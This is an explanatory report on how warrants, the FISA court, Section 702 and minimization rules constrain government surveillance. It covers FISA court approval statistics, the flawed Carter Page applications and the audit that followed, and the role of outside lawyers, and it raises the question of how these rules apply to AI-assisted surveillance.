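# Judicial-style authorization for government use of AI in surveillance

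## What are FISA court review, warrants and minimization?

Judicial-style authorization requires someone independent of the investigators to approve a defined intrusion, on stated grounds and within stated limits. The search warrant is the most familiar American form. Since 1978 the United States has also had a secret court for intelligence surveillance, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court. It is named after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs surveillance conducted inside the country for foreign intelligence. Minimization rules, a third kind of constraint, apply once an agency holds the data. They limit how long the agency may keep information about Americans, who may see it and how the agency may share it. Now that governments have begun to use AI in surveillance, these older constraints are an obvious place to look for rules.

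### The ordinary warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. A police officer ordinarily needs a warrant to search a house, and the university textbook *Fourth Amendment* lists the requirements. The officer must present evidence that establishes probable cause, a belief based on facts that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. That takes more than a hunch but less than proof. The officer must also swear that the evidence is true to the best of their knowledge and specify where the search will take place and what it is for. A "neutral and detached magistrate", independent of law enforcement, then decides whether to issue the warrant.

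An outsider decides whether to issue a warrant because the officer has a stake in the outcome. FindLaw's *The Need for a Warrant to Conduct a Search or Seizure* quotes the courts' description of police work as the "often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". It says the approver need not be a judge or even a lawyer, but must be neutral and able to tell whether probable cause exists.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States District Court* (1972) reprints the requirements for a federal wiretap application under a 1968 statute. The application had to state the offense, the place or line, the type of conversation, the speaker if known, the length of the tap and every earlier application against the same people. It also had to explain why other methods had failed or would probably fail. In an emergency, agents could start the tap before applying, but they had to apply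 for an order within 48 hours. If the judge refused, the tap counted as a violation of the statute.

### Why Congress created a secret court

Presidents had authorized national security wiretaps without a judge for more than a quarter of a century when that same 1972 case, usually known as Keith, reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Prosecutors had charged a man named Plamondon with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the government admitted that agents had overheard him on wiretaps that only the Attorney General had approved. It argued that the President's power to protect the nation made a warrant unnecessary. No justice voted for the government. The Court held that domestic security surveillance needs a judge's prior approval because Fourth Amendment freedoms are not safe when such surveillance is conducted "solely within the discretion of the Executive Branch", as quoted in *The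 Story of United States v. United States District Court (Keith)*. The ruling did not settle what the government could do against foreign powers and their agents.

In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho, weeks after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists. The committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. FBI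 headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI also hid microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and mailed King a recording, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

Investigations with narrow aims grew broader and continued for years. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for more than twenty-five years over possible Communist ties, though a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid such ties. Internal approval was a weak check. Since 1940 every warrantless wiretap had required the Attorney General's prior written approval, but the Church Committee found many cases in which agents ignored the requirement or the Attorney General signed afterwards. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document telling President Nixon that opening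 mail was illegal and had stopped, when in fact it was continuing.

The committee's vice chairman, John Tower, agreed that judges and Congress should be more involved but warned against restraining the President "unnecessarily". In 1978 Congress passed FISA, which required the agencies to seek a judge's approval for surveillance. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government.

### Three levels of control

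A judge's role today depends on who the target is, where the target is and where the agency collects the data. Much depends on whether the target is a U.S. person, a term that covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, and groups or companies that FISA treats as American.

An individual FISA order most closely resembles a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a federal officer applying for one must have the Attorney General's approval, identify or describe the target, swear to the facts, describe the communications sought, propose minimization rules and say how long the surveillance will last. The judge must find probable cause that the target is either a foreign power or its agent, not that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Under one narrow exception, the Attorney General may certify surveillance for up to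 a year without a judge's approval if it covers channels that only foreign powers use and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

Individual orders were poorly suited to the internet because foreign officials and terrorists abroad were using American email services, and reading their mail inside the United States could require the same order as reading an American's. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush bypassed this requirement with a classified authorization. Congress passed a temporary statute in 2007 and in 2008 passed Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies target non-Americans abroad without individual orders. The law lapsed in June 2026, though collection can continue until March 17, 2027 under existing court orders, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

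Under Section 702, the court reviews a yearly package of purposes and procedures called a certification. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, lists four certifications in force, covering foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. Each includes procedures for choosing targets, for searching what the agencies have collected, and for minimization. The court must find that these procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and it has often made the government amend them. RISAA, a 2024 law that renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote FBI search rules into statute, also requires the court to hear an outside lawyer in each yearly review. The court does not approve individual targets, who number in the hundreds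 of thousands a year according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence collection outside FISA, involves no court. It typically governs spying on foreigners overseas. It also allows surveillance of Americans, but agencies must follow guidelines approved by the Attorney General and use the least intrusive means available. If a technique would require a warrant in police work, the Attorney General must find, case by case, probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Where FISA also applies, the agency still needs an order from the FISA court. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (*Texas Law Review*, 2026) gives a useful account of the executive order.

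| | Individual FISA order | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical target | Someone in the United States | A non-American abroad | A non-American abroad |
| Place of collection | Inside the United States | Inside the United States, with American companies' help | Outside the United States |
| Who settles on the target | A judge, on the government's application | Agency analysts | Agency analysts |
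| What a judge approves | This target, on probable cause | The year's purposes and procedures | Nothing |
| How long approval lasts | The period in the order | Up to one year | No court sets a term |

### One email, step by step

Suppose that a government official in a foreign capital, who uses an American email service, writes to a professor in Ohio.

An NSA analyst has already picked the official as a target, and no judge sees the official's name. The analyst had to judge that the official was abroad, was not a U.S. person and was likely to have foreign intelligence covered by one of the certifications. If the analyst cannot establish whether someone abroad is American, the NSA presumes that the person is not, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. The government's own guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, says that three trained analysts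 review each proposed target and that the Justice Department later checks a record of every choice.

Next the email company hands over the official's mail under a directive from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The company may challenge the directive in the FISA court. The agencies also get the professor's exchanges with targets, but not the rest of the professor's mailbox. Capturing Americans' communications because they were in contact with a foreign target is called incidental collection, and it needs no separate approval. The agencies have never produced a reliable estimate of how many Americans' communications they collect this way.

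The email is then stored in raw form. Only analysts trained in the rules may see it, and each agency must delete it after a set period unless the agency has used it. The FBI receives only material relevant to a formally opened national security investigation. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, that meant about 3% of Section 702 targets in 2025. The court approved these storage rules as part of the yearly package.

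Months later, an FBI agent searches the communications already collected for the professor's address. Such a search is called a query, and this one is a U.S.-person query because the address is tied to an American. The agent must have a specific, factual reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. An FBI attorney must approve it first because the professor is an academic; a search for a journalist or a political campaign would need the deputy director's approval. The Justice Department must audit the query within 180 days. Again no judge takes part, though the FBI may now be seeking information about the professor rather than the official.

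If the email proves useful, an analyst writes a report and masks the professor's name with a label such as "named U.S. person #1". The analyst may leave the name in if readers need it to understand the intelligence. Officials who receive the report may later learn a masked name, and the agencies publish yearly counts of how often this happens. The executive branch makes these decisions itself. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's approval to use the email in a criminal case, and they may use it against the professor only in national security cases and a few other very serious ones.

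A judge acted only once in this process, to approve the year's procedures, quite possibly before the official wrote the email. No judge would have acted if the NSA had copied the same message from a cable overseas under Executive Order 12333. To get everything in the professor's mailbox, the FBI would have needed a judge's finding about the professor in particular.

### The parts of an authorization

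An authorization has seven parts, and a system can have some of them without the others.

- An independent approver. The person who decides does not belong to the investigation. The Attorney General failed this test in Keith.
- Stated grounds. The applicant puts the facts in writing, before the intrusion and preferably under oath.
- Limited scope. The approval names a person, place or account, and the kind of material sought.
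- Expiry. The approval ends on a date unless someone justifies it afresh. The NAACP investigation had no such date.
- A record of what the investigators did. Section 702 requires agencies to log every U.S.-person query term.
- Later audit, in which someone other than the user checks that record against the rules.
- Consequence. Something happens to the case, the data or the official when a search breaks the rules. In a criminal trial the defendant can find out how the police gathered the evidence and contest it. The target of intelligence surveillance may never learn of it.

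An ordinary warrant is strongest on the first four. Section 702 does not require a judge to approve each target and relies more on records and audits, so how well it protects Americans depends on whether agencies follow the rules after collection and on what happens when they do not.

### Why AI raises the question

The surveillance that led to these rules depended mostly on human labor. In the CIA's mail program, which ran for twenty years, people opened and photographed roughly 12,000 letters a year. Stored email has no envelopes to open, and a language model can do much of the reading. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that such a model can turn every stored message into a set of numbers that encodes its meaning, so that a search can connect two messages that have no words in common. The same article infers from heavily redacted records that American agencies have probably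 used AI-based tools on Section 702 data for several years. The FISA court approved automated processing at the NSA in 2023 and at the CIA in 2024, on the understanding that an analyst must still submit a query to see the results. The rules in the professor's case restrict who may search and for what purpose. They do much less to restrict how many such searches an agency may run in a day or how much it may piece together from them, which the number of available analysts used to limit.

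## How often does the FISA court refuse, and what does the rate show?

The FISA court almost never refuses an application in its final form. From 1979 through 2013, the government presented 35,333 applications and the court rejected 12, or about one in 2,900. Since 2015, a second count has also included the drafts that the government shows the court in advance. By that count, the court modified or refused, at least in part, 39% of what the government proposed in 2025. Neither count measures how many bad applications the court approved.

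### The record from 1979 to 2013

The older totals are sums of the yearly rows in EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table the privacy group compiled from the government's annual reports. The court received 15,247 applications between 1979 and 2002 and rejected none. It changed one order in 1980, and the change allowed the government to do something it had not requested. In 1997 the court found probable cause but declined to approve one application as written, and invited the government to amend it.

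In 2002 the court approved two applications with changes that the government would not accept. The government appealed, treating the changes as partial denials. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears such appeals, reversed the changes and instructed the court to grant the applications as submitted.

The first four rejections came in 2003, and at least two of them were not final. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, an older version of the table, describes both. In one case, the government returned with amended orders later the same day and the court approved them. In the other, the court reconsidered, granted part of the request, and approved a revised application against the same target in 2004. The other eight rejections came between 2006 and 2009, and three were partial.

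Modifications were also rare. The table lists about 530 over 35 years, or 1.5% of applications, and nearly three quarters of them date from 2003 to 2007. The yearly number fell from 86 in 2007 to 2 in 2008. Applications are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so the court's practice or the government's way of counting probably changed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *FISA Surveillance Applications Rose Slightly in 2012* called the annual reports "only minimally informative" for public oversight. The report for 2012, for example, did not indicate whether the court had refused or modified any request for a physical search.

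### What happens before a final application

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programs, and senators asked how the court worked. The court's presiding judge answered in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Walton, 2013).

Except in emergencies, the government must send the court a nearly final, unsigned application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge on duty that week. The lawyer points out weaknesses and may recommend a shorter period of surveillance or extra reporting. The lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view.

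The government then knows roughly how the judge will rule. It can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The annual statistics covered only the applications that reached the end of this process. Walton wrote that many others were altered or never filed, "often after an indication that a judge would not approve them".

The court began counting these changes in the summer of 2013. From July through September, 24.4% of the matters submitted to it involved substantive changes that resulted from its questions or actions. The official statistics left out most of this influence, showing 34 modifications in 1,588 applications, or 2%, for the whole year.

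Walton's figure includes cases in which the government supplied more information and then got everything it had asked for, so Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, overstates the letter's finding by taking it to mean that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications. Walton also warned that the exchanges were mostly informal, so deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". The figure covers only three months, though Walton had good reason to think they were typical.

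### The count since 2015

The USA FREEDOM Act, passed in June 2015, requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its own yearly figures. The office counts an application as denied if the judge refuses it or if the government drops it after learning that the judge would not grant it as proposed. It counts an order as modified if the court shortened the surveillance, changed the description of the target or the account, altered the minimization rules or imposed a new reporting duty. Changes at both the draft and final stages count.

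The first report by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts covered June to December 2015 and listed 1,010 applications of all kinds, with 169 orders modified and 5 applications denied. It included partial denials, where the judge approved some targets or methods but not others, among the modifications. The next year's report listed them separately, so even the 2015 and 2016 figures are not fully comparable.

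The table below includes only applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, because those figures are available for every year. The figures for 2016, 2017 and 2022 to 2024 come from the office's tables, those for 2018 to 2021 come from EPIC, and those for 2025 come from the Justice Department.

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full | Modified or denied |
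|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 34 (2.3%) | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 71 (5.2%) | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 67 (5.9%) | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 53 (6.1%) | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 34 (7.0%) | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 23 (5.9%) | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 23 (7.1%) | 32% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 14 (4.3%) | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 (4.9%) | 26% |
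| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 18 (7.0%) | 39% |

Most of the denials are partial. The court denied 24 of these applications in full in 2017, 7 in 2022, 1 in 2023, none in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

Comparing this series with the older one can't show that the court became far stricter, because before 2015 nobody published the number of drafts that the government dropped after a warning. Many people drew that conclusion anyway when the 2017 figures came out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Trump’s First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA “Denials”* (2018) notes that websites, blogs and newspapers were reporting more denials than in any year since 1978. *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on the surveillance blog emptywheel, correctly disputed those reports.

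The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025 in the same letter to Congress. By the department's method, the government filed 254 final applications. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250 and modified 8. By the Administrative Office's method, the court received 257 proposals, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The first method gives an approval rate of 100% for electronic surveillance, while the second gives a refusal rate of 7%, counting both partial and full denials. The second count exceeds the first by three, the same as the number of full denials, which suggests that those three proposals never became final applications.

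Comparisons within the newer series are safer. The share denied at least in part more than doubled between 2016 and 2017 and has stayed above 4% since. Stricter judges would produce that pattern, but so would weaker or more difficult applications. The newer count of modifications is narrower than Walton's because it leaves out cases where the government added facts but the order stayed the same. Even so, the court modified or denied 29% of applications of all kinds in 2017, compared with Walton's 24.4%, so judges were probably changing orders more often than in 2013.

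The report for 2017 describes one way the court can influence the government without ruling. In three matters, the judges told the government they were considering appointing an outside lawyer to argue a new question of law. The government then dropped or changed the proposal, so the court no longer had to decide the question. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded these as one modification, one partial denial and one full denial, and added that a similarly small number of such cases had occurred in earlier years.

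These percentages describe a shrinking part of surveillance. Applications in the table fell by 83% between 2016 and 2025. In 2025 the government used individual FISA orders for electronic surveillance against between 500 and 999 people. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), estimates 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Judges don't rule on those targets individually, so the refusal rate doesn't include them. The FBI also made more than 29,000 requests in 2025 through national security letters, which let it demand customer records from banks, telephone companies and internet providers without a judge's approval.

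### Rubber stamp or filter?

Critics have long cited the old approval rate as proof that the court is a rubber stamp. Clarke quotes several of them in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* The law professor Laura Donohue told the Senate in 2013 that the government's "rather remarkable success rate" raised a serious question about whether the court was doing its job. Theodore Ruger, another law professor, had called the rate "unparalleled in any other American court".

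Clarke replies that the applications the court receives are not a random sample of what the agencies would like to do. An application takes time and scarce experts, and government lawyers do not want to embarrass themselves before judges they will meet again. They have filed tens of thousands of applications and know what the court expects. If they are still unsure, the court signals its view before they file. So they have little reason to submit a losing application, and the approval rate will be close to 100% even if the judges are demanding.

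James Carr, a former judge of the court, thinks it approves so many requests because FISA's standard of probable cause is low. Clarke doubts this, because judges approve nearly as large a share of requests that must meet a higher standard.

Judges who have sat on the court reject the charge as well. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, said in March 2026 that the court required changes to about 20% of applications before approving them, as MLex (2026) reported. He described judges asking how the agents knew that the target, rather than the target's wife, would use a particular computer. In the table, the share of modified orders ranges from 21% to 26% between 2016 and 2024 and reaches 32% in 2025.

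Clarke's argument shows that a high approval rate does not prove the court is lax, but it gives no reason to think the court is strict. If the judges approved almost anything, government lawyers would learn that too, and the rate would still be close to 100%.

The approval rate can be nearly the same whether no weak applications are approved or many are. Suppose that agencies draft 1,000 applications and that 100 of them are weak, meaning that the facts do not justify surveillance. If the court's staff raise doubts and the government withdraws 90 of the weak drafts, the judge rules on the other 910, refuses the ten weak ones and approves 900, or 98.9%. If the government withdraws nothing and the judge refuses ten weak applications, the judge approves 990, or 99%, and 90 of those are weak.

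The number of withdrawals would distinguish these two worlds. The Administrative Office counts a draft that the government drops after a warning as a denial, so its figures would show 10% denied in the first world and 1% in the second. The series that began in 2015 is therefore much more useful than the old one.

In 2025, the FISA court fully denied about 1% of proposed orders and modified almost a third. A modification may mean that the judge removed an unjustified part of the request, or only that the judge asked for an extra progress report. The published tables do not separate modifications by type, so they do not show how much surveillance the court prevents. They also leave out drafts that Justice Department lawyers stop before the court sees them.

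Withdrawals are also limited as evidence, because they don't show how many weak drafts the court approved. In a third hypothetical world, 300 of the 1,000 drafts are weak, and the court stops 100 of them and approves the other 200. The Administrative Office would again report 10% denied, as in the first world, even though much unjustified surveillance went ahead.

The most informative figure would be the share of approved applications that turn out to be unfounded. It is zero in the first world, 9% in the second and 22% in the third. To estimate it, an independent reviewer would have to compare a random sample of approved applications with the underlying case files. None of the yearly reports includes this figure. The applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, count as approvals, although a later review found serious errors in them.

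In the newer figures, judges change or refuse between a quarter and two fifths of the applications they receive, so the charge that the court is a rubber stamp is not literally true. But the figures don't show whether the judges catch the applications that matter most.

### Criminal wiretaps and approval bodies abroad

Judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps at almost exactly the same rate as the FISA court approves its applications. Clarke counts 50,419 criminal wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012, of which judges approved 99.93%. Walton reported that judges failed to authorize 5 of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012, and concluded that the criminal approval rate was higher than the FISA court's. But by EPIC's count, in those five years the FISA court rejected 3 of 8,387 applications, one of them only in part, so both refusal rates were about 0.04%.

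emptywheel's blog post *Confirmed* (2017) goes further than Walton and argues that the FISA court is less of a rubber stamp than the courts that handle criminal wiretaps. It puts the denial rate in those courts at 0.06% for 2016. The FISA court's full denials that year came to about 0.5% of applications, but that figure includes drafts that the government dropped after a warning. Walton wrote that other federal courts use a very similar process of drafts and final applications for wiretaps, so counting only their final rulings may miss similar withdrawals.

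Judges also approve most requests in other procedures where they hear only one side, though the approval rate is lower the further the procedure is from police work. In the year to September 2008, judges approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants that let police search first and notify the owner later. In Connecticut, judges approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013. Clarke points out that in restraining-order cases the judge can later hear the other side.

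The same is true of many criminal wiretaps, but the defendant can challenge those at trial. This later check is rare for intelligence surveillance. In 2025, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information. A 99.9% approval rate is therefore more worrying in the FISA court, where a mistaken approval is much less likely to be discovered.

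Refusal figures from other countries also need careful interpretation, because the approving bodies rule on different things. In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister ordinarily decides to issue an intelligence warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The commissioner considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, but applies the principles courts use to review official decisions rather than deciding entirely afresh. The minister may already have rejected weak requests, so a low refusal rate among commissioners is as hard to interpret as the FISA court's.

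The Dutch review board, the TIB, also rules after a minister has approved the use of certain intrusive powers. It decides whether the approval was lawful, and its decision is binding. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews whether a minister had reasonable grounds for authorizing certain kinds of intelligence work. One such authorization can cover a whole program of foreign intelligence collection, while warrants against individuals go to the Federal Court. A refusal by the commissioner can therefore affect far more people than a refused wiretap, and is more like a rejected Section 702 certification than a rejected individual FISA order.

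## Can a court that hears only the government catch a false application?

A judge who hears only the government can tell when the facts stated in an application are too weak to justify surveillance, but it is much harder to tell when those facts are false, because the judge has no other account to compare them with. The best evidence comes from four applications to wiretap Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and from a later audit of 29 other applications.

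### How an application is built

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the steps in a FISA application. An FBI agent fills in a request form with the facts of the case and the reasons for using FISA. Field supervisors, headquarters officials and FBI lawyers approve the form, and a Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application, asking the agent for more information if needed. After the court's staff have commented on the draft, the FBI Director or deputy director certifies that ordinary investigative methods could not reasonably obtain the information. The Attorney General or a senior deputy then approves the application. An order against a U.S. person lasts up to 90 days, and the government must reapply to renew it.

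Someone must also swear that the facts are true. Until July 2021, that person was a program manager at FBI headquarters, who typically did not know the case well and relied on the field office.

The field office was supposed to follow the Woods procedures, which the FBI adopted in 2001 after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 terrorism applications. They require the agent to keep a "Woods file" with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor sign a form confirming that they have checked the file. For a renewal, the agent must check the old statements again as well as the new ones.

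The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes the Woods procedures as a way to ensure accuracy when there is no opposing party, but they are a weak substitute for one. A complete Woods file shows that each statement has support, but it does not show that the agent included everything the judge should know. When a statement comes from an informant, the agent has to document only that the informant said it and does not need a second source to confirm that it is true.

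### The Carter Page applications

In August 2016 the FBI opened an investigation of Page, as part of a wider inquiry into whether Trump's campaign was coordinating with Russian interference in the election. The investigators wanted a FISA order that month, but government lawyers thought they needed more evidence that Page was a Russian agent.

On September 19 the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer hired by the research firm Fusion GPS to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The reports described Page as a go-between in a conspiracy between Russia and the campaign. Two days later the FBI told the Justice Department that it was ready to apply. The court approved surveillance in October and renewed it three times, for about 11 months in all. A different judge handled each application.

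The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application, and the FBI repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more. Some of the most serious were:

| What the judges read | What the FBI had on file |
|---|---|
| Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers were grounds for suspicion. | Page had told another US agency about contacts with one of them. The agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and one of its employees thought Page had been candid. |
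| Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". | Steele's FBI handler said that most of it was uncorroborated and that none had been used in a criminal case. |
| Page acted as an intermediary for Paul Manafort, then the campaign's manager. | Page had told an FBI informant, in a recorded conversation, that the two had "literally never met". |
| Page met secretly with two influential Russians in Moscow. | Page had denied this to an informant in October 2016. The application used other remarks that Page made to an informant that month. |
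| The FBI had interviewed Steele's main source and found the source "truthful and cooperative" (last two renewals). | The source's account contradicted key claims in Steele's reports. |

The judges had some warning. The first application reported Page's public denials, and a footnote said the FBI "speculates" that the person who hired Steele wanted material to discredit Trump's campaign. The footnote was there because Stuart Evans, a senior Justice Department lawyer, had kept asking about Steele's possible political bias.

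Asking questions did not always help. In September 2016 the lawyer drafting the first application asked the agent whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that the relationship was "dated", that it fell between 2004 and 2007, and that it was outside the application's scope. The other agency had given the FBI the correct dates a month earlier, and they overlapped with some of the contacts that the application used as evidence against Page.

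The question came up again in June 2017, after Page told reporters he had helped US agencies. The supervisory agent who was to swear to the last renewal wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer asked the other agency, and its liaison replied that, as far as they could recall, Page had or had once had a relationship with it. The FBI lawyer forwarded this reply to the Justice Department lawyer, who saw no need to pursue it. The FBI lawyer then inserted the words "not a source" into the liaison's email and sent it to the supervisory agent, who relied on it and signed.

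The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance, or that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone. But it received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. It declined to guess whether the court would have refused the applications if the judges had known all the relevant facts.

The Inspector General's staff found these errors by examining more than a million documents and interviewing more than 100 witnesses. The judges had only the applications and the government's answers to their questions. An approver in that position can test whether the stated facts are sufficient, but not whether they are true. The lawyers who held back the case in August 2016 were testing for sufficiency, and Steele's reports passed that test regardless of their accuracy. An AI company that approved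 a surveillance use based on the agency's own description would have the same problem.

### The audit of 29 applications

The Page applications went through more layers of review than usual, but three separate, hand-picked FBI teams still got basic facts wrong. Inspector General Michael Horowitz therefore wanted to know whether routine applications had similar problems.

Auditors visited eight FBI field offices, which had filed more than 700 applications against U.S. persons in the five years to September 2019. They chose 29 applications that roughly matched the mix of terrorism and counterintelligence cases, and compared each with its Woods file. The sample was not random, so its error rate cannot simply be applied to all applications.

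Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find four of the files and did not know whether three of those had ever existed. All of the other 25 applications contained statements that their files contradicted or did not clearly support. These applications averaged about 20 problems each, and one had about 65.

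In April 2020 the court ordered the government to assess how serious the problems were. The FBI and the Justice Department searched their other records and reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. They judged four of these to be material, meaning capable of influencing the court's finding of probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined that finding. The auditors counted another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the Woods file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere. The audit also prompted an inventory of more than 7,000 applications, which found at least 183 Woods files missing or incomplete, including the original four files.

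One of the material errors concerned a target's favorable remarks about an organization. The application left out evidence that the target had made them to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another application named a group that the target supposedly supported, when the evidence showed support only for a cause.

Of the 205 errors that the government called non-material, 80 were wrong dates or typing mistakes, and 93 were other differences from the source document. The FBI could find no supporting document for another 17, and the remaining 15 misidentified the type of source. The government also classed as non-material an application's statement that a target had returned from the country at the center of the investigation, when the source document named a country on a different continent.

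The FBI defended its record in June 2020, saying that reviewers had flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications, or 2.4%, and that only one error was material. In July it pointed out that all 29 applications predated the more than 40 corrective actions its director had ordered in December 2019. John Demers, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division, said he was pleased that every application had a sufficient basis for probable cause.

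The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought such statements showed too much tolerance for error. It noted that the FBI's July statement mentioned misspellings and slightly wrong dates but left out the other kinds of error, which made up the majority. The FBI and the National Security Division nevertheless accepted all ten of its recommendations.

The FBI's figures are good evidence that most of what the court reads is not false, but they are much less reassuring about cases like Page's. The Justice Department decided which errors were material, and the Inspector General made no independent judgment. The auditors also did not look for facts that agents had left out, and omissions were the main problem in the Page case. An agent could therefore leave out everything favorable to the target and still have a perfect Woods file.

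Earlier internal checks had found many errors but changed little. FBI and Justice Department reviewers had examined 42 applications from the same eight offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them, none of which they reported as material. Field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check, and Horowitz found that FBI headquarters had not used the results to look for patterns.

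The court also depended on the government's account of the repairs. In November 2020 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods files. Field offices had only just reassembled some of them, and the department did not tell the court how many.

### Certifying that an application is accurate

Since July 2021, the field agent who knows the case, rather than a manager at headquarters, has usually sworn to the application. New rules also spell out how agents should document each fact, and the Justice Department planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would check. In 2020 its lawyers began reviewing applications for important facts that agents had left out. These reviews come closest to addressing what went wrong in the Page case, but they cover only a sample of applications.

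A signed certification gives the signer a reason to be careful and makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it does not help when the signer has been misled. For example, the supervisory agent who swore to the last Page renewal had asked the right question and received a doctored answer.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the Woods file. Agents and supervisors who already believe in a case may assume its facts are supported without fully checking.

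### Outside lawyers in a secret court

Congress has also tried to make the court's proceedings less one-sided. The 2015 USA FREEDOM Act provided for outside lawyers, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who advise the judges and may argue against the government. The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case.

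EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists some of the legal questions on which amici have advised. They include whether the government could keep telephone records after the 2015 reform took effect, and whether it could vet immigrants, partly by automated means, without suspecting them of anything. The Page applications depended mainly on factual questions about whether Steele's reports were reliable and what the FBI had left out, so the 2015 rule would probably not have required an amicus.

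RISAA sets a stricter requirement for the yearly Section 702 reviews. The court must appoint an amicus even if there is no new question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court must normally rule within 60 days of the submission or the appointment, whichever comes first, which limits the amicus's time to prepare.

The court has used the system regularly. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the FISA court and its appeals court made seven amicus appointments in 2024, involving five people, and never invoked the exceptions. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that amici took part in every Section 702 submission from RISAA's passage through the 2025 reviews. Less is known about 2026 because the government had still not published the court's March 2026 order by early December, according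 to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Amici have had some effect. The NSA searches Section 702 data to help vet foreign travelers, and in 2025 amici warned that collection under the proposed certification on drug trafficking would bring more information about Americans into those searches. The court addressed the concern, and the government put further limits on sharing what the searches revealed about Americans. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board say that the court and the government have frequently accepted amici's arguments, but the staff describe only this example in detail and give no count.

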